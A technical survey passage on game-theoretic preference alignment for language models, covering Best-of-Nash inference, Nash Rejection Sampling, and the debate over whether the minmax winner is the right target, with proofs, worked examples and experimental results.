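Solving the linear program by interior-point methods takes time proportional to about N^3.5, while each round of updates takes time proportional to N². Hosseini and colleagues found that solving time rose steeply with N for Best-of-Nash and stayed nearly flat for Nash Mirror Descent. At N = 64 the difference hardly matters, because generating 64 responses and running the judge 2,016 times takes far longer than either algorithm's calculation. Nash Mirror Descent, for example, needs at most 177 rounds to reach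 a gap of 0.1 on the judge's table, which is less than a million multiplications.

### The guarantee

The judge only estimates P, so the theorem bounds the duality gap under the true preferences in terms of two quantities. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the judge's probabilities on pairs drawn from the reference policy. The *universal coverage* C_uni is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy,

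C_uni = max_π Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y).

The coefficient has the same form as the one for recorded data, but the maximum runs over all policies. If N is at least 4 · ln(2/ε) · C_uni, the expected gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3 · ε · C_uni. For Nash Mirror Descent, the bound is 5 · ε · C_uni. The proof for Best-of-Nash has three parts.

1. *Nothing on the list beats the solution under the judge.* Best-of-Nash solves the judge's table exactly, so every listed response, and every mixture of them, wins at most half the time by the judge's estimate.

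2. *The judge can't be too wrong about two policies.* The error in the win rate between policies ρ and π̂ is an average of errors on single pairs. The policies may produce some pairs much more often than π_ref does, which gives the errors on those pairs more weight than they have in ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total error is at most ε · √(C(ρ) · C(π̂)), where C is the coverage coefficient. This is at most ε · C_uni, so it adds at most 2 · ε · C_uni to the gap.

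3. *The list leaves out little.* The strongest opponent may be a response that isn't on the list. With N as large as the theorem requires, this possibility adds at most ε² · C_uni, and the sum is below 3 · ε · C_uni.

No other method could do much better in the worst case. Hosseini and colleagues construct games with K equally likely responses in which every method that relies on the judge has a gap of at least ε · C_uni/(2√2), about an eighth of the upper bound. Suppose the judge believes that the first response beats each of the others 60% of the time and that the others all tie. The judge is right about every pair except the first and second. If the first actually beats the second 80% of the time, the best policy always gives the first. If the second actually beats the first 60% of the time, the best policy always gives the second. The judge's table is the same in both cases, so any policy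 based on it has a gap of at least 0.1 in one of them.

With 1,000 responses, that single mistake makes ε only about 0.0003, because ε averages over a million ordered pairs. This averaging is why the bound grows in proportion to coverage. When a reward model scores each response, a mistake about one response is averaged over only 1,000 responses, so the corresponding lower bound from Huang and colleagues grows only with the square root of coverage. That bound also uses the coverage of one good policy instead of universal coverage.

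Hosseini and colleagues conclude that general preferences are fundamentally harder than scores. Their construction supports the faster growth, but it doesn't show that the reference policy has to cover every response, because in each version the policy covers the winner as poorly as anything else. The earlier result on recorded data is better evidence for that requirement, since covering the winner wasn't enough there.

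### One over the smallest probability

Universal coverage has a simpler form. For any policy π,

Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) ≤ (1 / min_y π_ref(y)) · Σ π(y)² ≤ 1 / min_y π_ref(y),

and a policy that always gives the rarest response reaches this limit. C_uni is therefore one over the reference policy's smallest response probability. It can't be less than the number of possible responses, because the rarest of K responses has a probability of at most 1/K.

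The table shows what the theorem requires to guarantee a gap of 0.1 for Best-of-Nash in the most favourable case, when all responses are equally likely.

| Possible responses | Largest judge error, in percentage points | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 256 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | about 44,000 |

The required number of draws always exceeds the number of possible responses. With that many draws, the chance that any particular response is missing is at most (ε/2)⁴, so the list almost certainly contains every response the model could give. A developer who can draw that many responses could write them all out and solve the full game directly.

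For 200-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, C_uni has at least 940 digits. The theorem would require more draws than there are possible responses, and the bound would exceed 1 for any judge with a realistic error. The guarantee is informative when the model chooses among a few labels or multiple-choice answers, but for free text the only evidence for the method is experimental.

Using a game also doesn't remove best-of-N's weakness on long lists. Suppose the model gives a particular bad response once in a thousand draws, and the judge estimates that it beats every other response 90% of the time when it really loses 80% of the time. Whenever this response is on the list, the judge's estimates make it the Condorcet winner, so Best-of-Nash always returns it. The judge's root-mean-square error from this mistake is only about 3 percentage points.

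The list can also miss good responses. A response that the model gives 1% of the time has only a 47% chance of appearing among 64 draws. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning is still necessary when the model almost never gives a good response.

### The experiments

The main experiment used a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on example answers. For each prompt, the model generated 64 answers and an 8-billion-parameter preference model compared them. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared the chosen answer with a reference answer from the dataset. It judged each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts differed, the result counted as a draw, worth half a win. TLDR is a summarisation dataset, and the other two datasets contain general requests.

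| Dataset | Model alone | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* gives no error bars, but each dataset had only 100 test prompts, so the margin of error on a single win rate is up to about 10 percentage points. The margin on the difference between two methods is up to about 14 points, though using the same prompts for both probably narrows it. The gains of about 25 points on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback are too large to be chance. The gain of 10.6 points on TLDR is less certain, and the differences between the two algorithms are too small to interpret.

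The most informative comparison is with the last column, a version of best-of-N that uses the same candidates and judge but returns the response with the highest average win rate against the rest of the list (a Borda count). It comes within 1 point of Best-of-Nash on two datasets and about 3 points on the third. The gap is small because the methods often agree. Hosseini and colleagues checked lists of 64 and found that in 73.8% of them the Borda winner was also a Condorcet winner, so all three methods return the same response. They argue that this agreement comes from the data and doesn't make computing the equilibrium redundant. That is true for lists without a Condorcet winner, but most of the improvement in this experiment comes from choosing among 64 responses with a good judge, and very little from solving the game.

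A second comparison tested Best-of-Nash, using a pairwise judge, against best-of-N, using an ordinary reward model. The researchers trained the judge and the reward model from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons, then drew 128 candidates per prompt. The win rate against the response that people had preferred was 47% for a random candidate, 64% for best-of-N and 68% for Best-of-Nash. The 4-point lead is within the margin of error for 100 prompts. If the lead is real, it could come from the judge being more accurate than the reward model rather than from the Nash selection rule, since the test didn't combine the judge with a simpler rule. Best-of-Nash needed 8,128 comparisons per prompt, while best-of-N needed 128 scores.

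The methods also compare well with training. On TLDR, they matched the same Llama model trained with DPO. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, Best-of-Nash scored 50.5% on HelpSteer2 and Nash Mirror Descent scored 52.0%, compared with 34.2% for the model alone and about 41% after training with Nash-MD-PG (41.5% in the paper's table, 40.5% in its text). But this was a weak version of Nash-MD-PG. It trained for one pass through the data with a mixture weight of 0.5, and a weight of 0.125 did much better in Munos and colleagues' experiments.

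A model also needs to be trained only once, while Best-of-Nash needs new comparisons for every question. SPPO used about 600,000 comparisons for its three rounds of training. Best-of-Nash with 64 candidates uses that many to answer about 300 questions. Best-of-Nash therefore makes most sense for occasional important questions, or for models that the developer can't train.

### Nash Rejection Sampling

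*Nash Rejection Sampling*, a method with a similar name, does change the model. It uses sampling to find opponents for training. Liu and colleagues introduced it in the March 2025 version of their paper on when the minmax winner is a mixture.

It starts from the regularised game, in which the opponent's best reply to a policy π is

b(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(−P(π ≻ y)/τ).

Substituting this into the game leaves a maximisation over π alone. Each training step then works as follows.

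1. Draw responses from the current policy, to estimate its win rate against any opponent.
2. Draw a response y from the reference policy and keep it with probability exp(−P(π ≻ y)/τ). Repeat until there are enough opponents.
3. Reward each of the policy's responses by its average win rate against those opponents, and update the model with PPO.

The second step is *rejection sampling*. The responses it keeps follow the distribution b, even though nobody can compute the normalising constant. Rejection sampling becomes very slow when the penalty is weak. If the policy wins half the time against a typical draw, the procedure keeps about one draw in 150 with τ = 0.1 and one in 10²⁷ with τ = 0.008.

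The paper's printed acceptance test appears to be reversed, because it keeps a draw with probability 1 − exp(−P(π ≻ y)/τ). For A, B and C with a uniform policy and τ = 0.1, the correct opponent produces A 58% of the time and B and C 21% each. The printed test accepts almost every draw, so its opponent produces each response about a third of the time, as the reference policy does. A program using this test would train against an almost fixed opponent, an approach that produced poor policies in Munos and colleagues' experiments.

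Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,048 prompts and tested it on 512 others. It won 60.6% of comparisons against the starting model, 51.8% against Online IPO and 49.0% against ordinary PPO. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the three trained models are indistinguishable. The researchers had no suitable preference model and used a Bradley–Terry reward model as the judge, so the experiment contained no preference cycles for the game to resolve.

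## The dispute over whether the minmax winner is the right target (2025 to 2026)

Researchers who develop these methods mostly assume that the minmax winner is worth computing. Since 2025, others have examined that assumption. Defenders of the minmax winner cite majority rule and a guarantee about average benefit. Critics point out that it can ignore 49% of the population, and some propose other targets. How much the dispute matters in practice also depends on how often real preferences form cycles.

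### Majority rule

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues for the minmax winner from the voting axioms, above all majority rule. In its main example, five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's first choice, so the minmax winner always answers blue. But across everyone's pairwise choices, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2, so Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of each comparison put red first. If green is removed, the scores put blue first, although nobody's preference between red and blue has changed.

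The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which they trained on 2,048 simulated comparisons to name a favourite colour. The model trained with ordinary RLHF almost always answered red when there were three colours and blue when there were two, while the one trained with Swamy and colleagues' self-play method answered blue both times. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, and the RLHF model settled on one arbitrarily. The experiment confirms that training can reach a known winner, but it doesn't test the method on real text because there were only three possible answers, each one word long.

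Red is a defensible answer, though, because nobody ranks it last, while two people out of five rank blue last. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, red averages 0.7 and blue 0.6, a difference that majority rule ignores.

*Jackpot!* also claims that the minmax winner is independent of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense". Removing a response that the winner never gives, such as green, changes nothing, but removing one that it sometimes gives can change the winner a lot. In the running example, the winner gives A one third of the time and C half the time. Without B, it always gives C, although nobody's preference between A and C has changed.

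### Average benefit

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, offer a defence that doesn't rely on majority rule. They assume that each person values every response at some number between 0 and 1, called its utility. A person with utilities u(y) and u(y') prefers y with probability

σ(s · (u(y) − u(y'))),

where s measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. With s = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, but the population as a whole need not.

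The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's own policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the benefit they could have had. For the minmax winner, the distortion is exactly

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

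For RLHF without a KL penalty, the best known upper bound is the square of this number.

| s | Minmax winner | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true distortion may be lower than the table's upper bounds, but for large s it is at least about s, which is twice the minmax winner's distortion.

The proof for the minmax winner is short. The curve σ has its greatest slope, 1/4, at zero and flattens on both sides. Writing U(y) for the average utility of y across the population, this gives

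P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ s · [U(y)/4 − ℓ · U(y')], where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.

We now average both sides over responses y from the minmax winner and y' from the policy with the highest average utility. The left side can't be negative, because nothing beats the winner more than half the time, so the right side can't be either. The best average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the winner's, and substituting for ℓ gives the formula above.

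No method can guarantee less distortion if each person supplies only one comparison and the list of responses is long. Suppose s = 5 and 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel, so every pair of responses is tied. The special response has an average utility of 0.025, compared with about 0.01 for each of the others, but no method can tell from the verdicts which response is special. Even if each person supplies several comparisons, the same limit applies to any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses every contest.

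RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay near a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues describe a kind of population in which this happens, and the following numbers illustrate it for s = 5. Suppose 97% of people value three responses, called ideal, decent and niche, at 1, 0.2 and 0, while the other 3% value the niche response at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all the recorded comparisons involve the ideal response, but the reference policy almost never gives it, so the KL limit forces the policy to choose between decent and niche.

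The niche response beats the ideal one 3.6% of the time and the decent response beats it 3.2% of the time, so the fitted scores put niche above decent. RLHF then gives people an average utility of 0.03, when it could have given them 0.19. In a direct comparison, decent beats niche 71% of the time, so the minmax winner within the same KL limit gives the decent response. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s in such cases, while the minmax winner's formula stays the same. They also extend the guarantee to the regularised game, where it compares the policy's average utility with that of the best policy no further from the reference.

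This is a strong argument for the minmax winner when the recorded comparisons don't match what the model can produce. But distortion is a worst-case measure, and RLHF can do better in other cases. With the colour utilities above and s = 5, RLHF would still choose red, worth 0.7, while the minmax winner would choose blue, worth 0.6. The guarantee is also weak for decisive people. With s = 10, the minmax winner is guaranteed only a fifth of the best average utility. The approach also assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's on a common scale.

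### Cycles in a random population

In their paper on when the minmax winner is a mixture, Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. They prove that some set of scores can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle, assuming no ties. They then calculate how likely a cycle is when m judges each rank n responses at random. In their *Luce model*, every response has a weight. A judge draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds and there are at least three judges, the chance of a cycle is at least

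1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of judges and the bounds.

Three judges who rank three responses at random produce a cycle in one case out of 18. A list of ten responses contains 120 sets of three, so on average between six and seven of those sets would be cyclic. Cycles can also occur in a large population. When Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

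The cycles in the theorem come from keeping the number of judges fixed while the list of responses grows, so they don't show that the wider population has circular preferences. In the Luce model, the probability that a judge ranks y above y' is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the weights differ, a majority of a large enough population will therefore prefer the higher-weight response in every pair, and there will be no cycles. The cycles are still a real problem for a developer who has three people label each prompt.

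The model also lacks the agreement that real judges show. If three judges ranked 64 responses at random, a Condorcet winner would exist a little under a third of the time. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiment, lists of 64 sampled responses had a Condorcet winner at least 73.8% of the time under a trained judge.

### The minority in a 51/49 split

Suppose a prompt has only two responses, brief and detailed, and 51% of people prefer the brief one. The minmax winner gives the brief response every time, so the other 49% never get the response they prefer. If two people in a hundred switch to preferring the detailed response, the minmax winner gives that one every time instead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of this kind to argue against both RLHF and the minmax winner. Munos and colleagues had argued that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the population,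 but their example relied on a cycle of preferences to smooth the change, and two responses can't form a cycle.

Kim and colleagues propose that a response's probability should be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The minmax winner violates this for any positive fraction, because it can give zero probability to a response that 49% of people rank first.

The obvious alternative is a proportional policy, which gives the brief response 51% of the time and the detailed one 49% of the time. On average, someone who asks once gets their preferred answer 50.02% of the time, compared with 51% under the minmax winner. But members of both groups now get their preferred answer about half the time. The proportional policy is also close to optimal by the minmax winner's own standard, with a duality gap of only about 0.01. It does worse with a 70/30 split, where the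 share of people who get their preferred answer falls from 70% to 58% and the gap is 0.12.

Whether proportional answers are fair depends on the question. They make sense for matters of taste, but if 10% of people prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a proportional policy gives that answer 10% of the time. The minmax winner never gives it if a majority prefers the right answer to each alternative.

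The minmax winner can reflect a minority's strong feelings. Suppose the 49% value the detailed response at 1 and the brief one at 0, while the 51% value the brief response at 0.1 and the detailed one at 0. In Gölz and colleagues' model with s = 5, the majority is nearly indifferent and often picks the detailed response. The detailed response then wins 68% of comparisons, so the minmax winner always gives it. If people instead always choose their favourite, however slight their preference, the comparisons don't record this difference in intensity, and the minmax winner always gives the brief response.

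### Can a game reproduce the population's shares?

Changing the payoffs doesn't easily solve the problem. With two responses, the majority's favourite is a Condorcet winner, so a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner can't also give the responses 51/49 shares. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth, learnable transformation of the payoffs in their games can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a given target policy, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

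Their game has no KL penalty, and adding one does produce a mixture. With a uniform reference policy, the regularised winner gives the brief response e^(0.01/τ) times as often as the detailed one, so it gives the brief response 52.5% of the time when τ = 0.1 and 78% when τ = 0.008. The shares therefore depend on the strength of the penalty as well as on the population.

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, one combination of payoff, penalty and reference policy makes the regularised winner match the shares exactly. If the payoff is the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), the penalty is 1 and the reference policy is uniform, the regularised winner is proportional to e^(r(y)), where r(y) is the response's score. In the two-response example, this gives 51% and 49%. But the match depends on the uniform reference policy, which language models don't have. If the reference policy gives the brief response 90%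 of the time, the regularised winner gives it within half a percentage point of 90%.

Random dictatorship, which answers with the favourite of a randomly chosen person, is exactly proportional. But pairwise data don't always determine how many people rank each response first. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. Every pair is then tied. Every pair is also tied if half ranks them y, x, z and the other half ranks them z, x, y. Yet x is the favourite of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

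Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which shares are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy from that set. The comparisons set an upper limit on each share. If 30% of people rank a response first, it must win at least 30% of the time against every other response, so its share can't exceed its lowest win rate. Their method also limits how much a group can gain by giving false preferences, and has a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

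The proportional guarantee counts only first choices, so it suits a short list of responses better than free text. Among thousands of similar responses, almost everyone could have a different favourite, and a response that everyone ranks second would have no guaranteed share.

### Showing people several answers

A developer can also serve a divided population by showing several responses and letting each person choose. Cai and Zheng (2026) ask in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* how often k responses from one policy can beat a single response from any competitor. The k responses beat the competitor's if a person choosing from all k + 1 picks one of the k.

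They prove that the best possible guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for two responses and 90% for nine. No policy can guarantee more, because if everyone is indifferent between all possible responses, the competitor's response is as likely to be chosen as any other, so it wins 1/(k + 1) of the time.

The minmax winner can fall far short of this. In the 51/49 example, every draw from it is the same brief response, so a competitor that gives the detailed response wins 49% of the time no matter how many draws a person sees. Cai and Zheng prove that, for any k, there are populations in which k draws from the minmax winner can't guarantee a win rate noticeably above 1/2.

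Their alternative is a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one response and tries to have it chosen by a person who picks the best. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. By symmetry, each player then wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and nobody can win more by switching to another policy. The k players who stay with the equilibrium policy therefore beat any competitor at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

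For two draws in the 51/49 example, the equilibrium policy gives the brief response 53% of the time and the detailed one 47%, if people pick at random between identical copies. Two draws from this policy win at least two thirds of the time against either response, and about 75% of people see their favourite among the two draws. With a 70/30 split, the equilibrium policy still gives the majority's favourite every time, because two copies of it win 70% of comparisons. With k draws, a response is guaranteed some probability only if more than 1/(k + 1) of people rank it first.

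The policy's guarantee is weaker when people see fewer responses than it was designed for. If it is designed for k draws and people see only one, the guarantee falls to 1/(k + 1), below the minmax winner's 1/2. The loss can be much smaller in practice. For example, a single draw from the 53/47 policy still wins at least 49.5% of the time. The game is also harder to solve, because no-regret self-play has no general guarantee of converging to an equilibrium when there are more than two players.

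The result is a good reason to use a different target for products that show several drafts. It doesn't count against the minmax winner when a person sees only one answer, since no policy can then guarantee more than 1/2.

### A chain of improvements

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* argues that the minmax game's aim of preparing for the worst possible opponent may be too pessimistic for a language model, and that people more naturally start from a response and look for a better one.

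The method starts with a response x and moves to a response y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger when people are more likely to prefer y to x. Repeating this gives a *Markov chain*, a random process in which each move depends only on the current response. The target is the chain's *stationary distribution*, the policy that stays the same after another move.

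The paper considers two ways to define U, one of which is the log-odds that y is preferred to x. With this definition and a uniform reference policy over A, B and C, a chain at A has weights of 1 for staying, 0.25 for moving to B and 1.5 for moving to C. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 36%, 9% and 55%. From B, the probabilities are 74% for A, 18% for B and 8% for C. From C, they are 17% for A, 58% for B and 25% for C. The stationary distribution is about 40% A, 28% B and 32% C.

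The other definition is U(x, y) = P(y ≻ x) − 1/2. Its stationary distribution is about 36% A, 32% B and 32% C, almost the same as the regularised winner with τ = 1. The paper proves that the two targets nearly coincide when preferences are close to what scores could represent. In that case, one step of either method approximates RLHF with each response's average preference as its score, and the second step adds most of the effect of cycles.

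The chain converges quickly when cycles are weak. For this second definition of U on A, B and C, the theorem guarantees that each step reduces the distance to the target by at least four fifths.

However, the chain doesn't approach the minmax winner as preferences count for more relative to the reference policy. When U is multiplied by a large number, the chain almost always moves to the response that most often beats the current one. It goes from A to C to B and back to A, so it spends a third of its time at each. Unlike the minmax winner, the resulting policy doesn't depend on the size of the margins.

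### One player moves first

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) keeps two players but has them move in turn. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*. In the general formulation in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Follower chooses the best reply to the Leader's strategy, and the Leader chooses its strategy anticipating that reply.

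The Leader's best strategy depends on what the Follower sees. If the Follower sees only the Leader's policy and there is no KL penalty, the Leader's best choice is the minmax winner, because by von Neumann's theorem moving first is no disadvantage in a zero-sum game when players can mix. If the Follower sees the actual response, as in Pásztor and colleagues' version, mixing no longer helps the Leader. The Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B, so the Leader gives A, whose worst result is better than that of B or C. This is the Simpson–Kramer rule, which can choose a response that loses to every other response.

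| Target on A, B and C | A | B | C | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minmax winner | 33% | 17% | 50% | 0 |
| Markov chain, log-odds | 40% | 28% | 32% | 0.101 |
| Markov chain, P − 1/2 | 36% | 32% | 32% | 0.127 |
| Leader's response | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.200 |

The duality gap measures how close a policy is to the minmax winner, so it isn't neutral in this dispute. The leader–follower approach also aims to produce a pair of policies, and a developer would normally show people the Follower's improved response. Pásztor and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and report that the Follower could improve responses from other model families without further training. But the leader–follower approach doesn't help the minority in the 51/49 example. Once the Leader gives the brief response, the Follower does best by repeating it, because the detailed one would win only 49%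 of the time.

### How often preferences form cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures cycles in language model judges by having a judge compare three models' answers to the same instruction and counting the percentage of instructions for which its preferences are non-transitive. This percentage doesn't show how severe each violation is. If the judge always prefers the first model to the second and the second to the third, it counts as non-transitive whether it prefers the first to the third 49% of the time or never. The paper therefore adds a measure of how far the judge's preferences are from being transitive. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier research found significant non-transitivity even in GPT-4, and that using six prompt templates reduced it only slightly.

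Random error can look like a cycle. A judge that flips a fair coin for each pair produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three responses. If a judge has a consistent ranking but gives the wrong verdict with probability e, independently for each pair, the chance of a cycle is e(1 − e). At the 13.6% rate that Yagubyan measured on closely matched pairs, nearly 12% of triples would look cyclic even if no real cycles existed. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by repeating each comparison.

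Measured rates can be much lower than that. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* reports only 1.4% for PairRM, but that figure covers one small judge and one kind of text. Harder or more subjective prompts could produce more cycles.

There is less evidence about how common cyclic preferences are among people. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as a real-world example, but one example doesn't show how often cycles occur. Munos and colleagues' pairwise judge was only about two points more accurate than their reward model. This indirectly suggests that strong cycles weren't common in their human comparisons, because common cycles should have made the difference larger.

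When cycles are rare, computing the minmax winner usually improves less on choosing the highest-scored response. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model estimates every preference probability to within δ. Under the model, the highest-scored response wins at least half the time against any other, so the true probability that another response beats it is at most 1/2 + δ. Always giving the highest-scored response therefore has a duality gap of at most 2δ. The closest Bradley–Terry model to PairRM was wrong by about 3 percentage points on average. If no single error were larger than that, the gap would be at most 0.06, but errors on the pairs that determine the gap could be much larger than the average.

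However, rare cycles don't guarantee a close fit. The five people choosing between red, blue and green have no majority cycle, since blue beats both other colours and red beats green. RLHF still gives a different result from the minmax winner.
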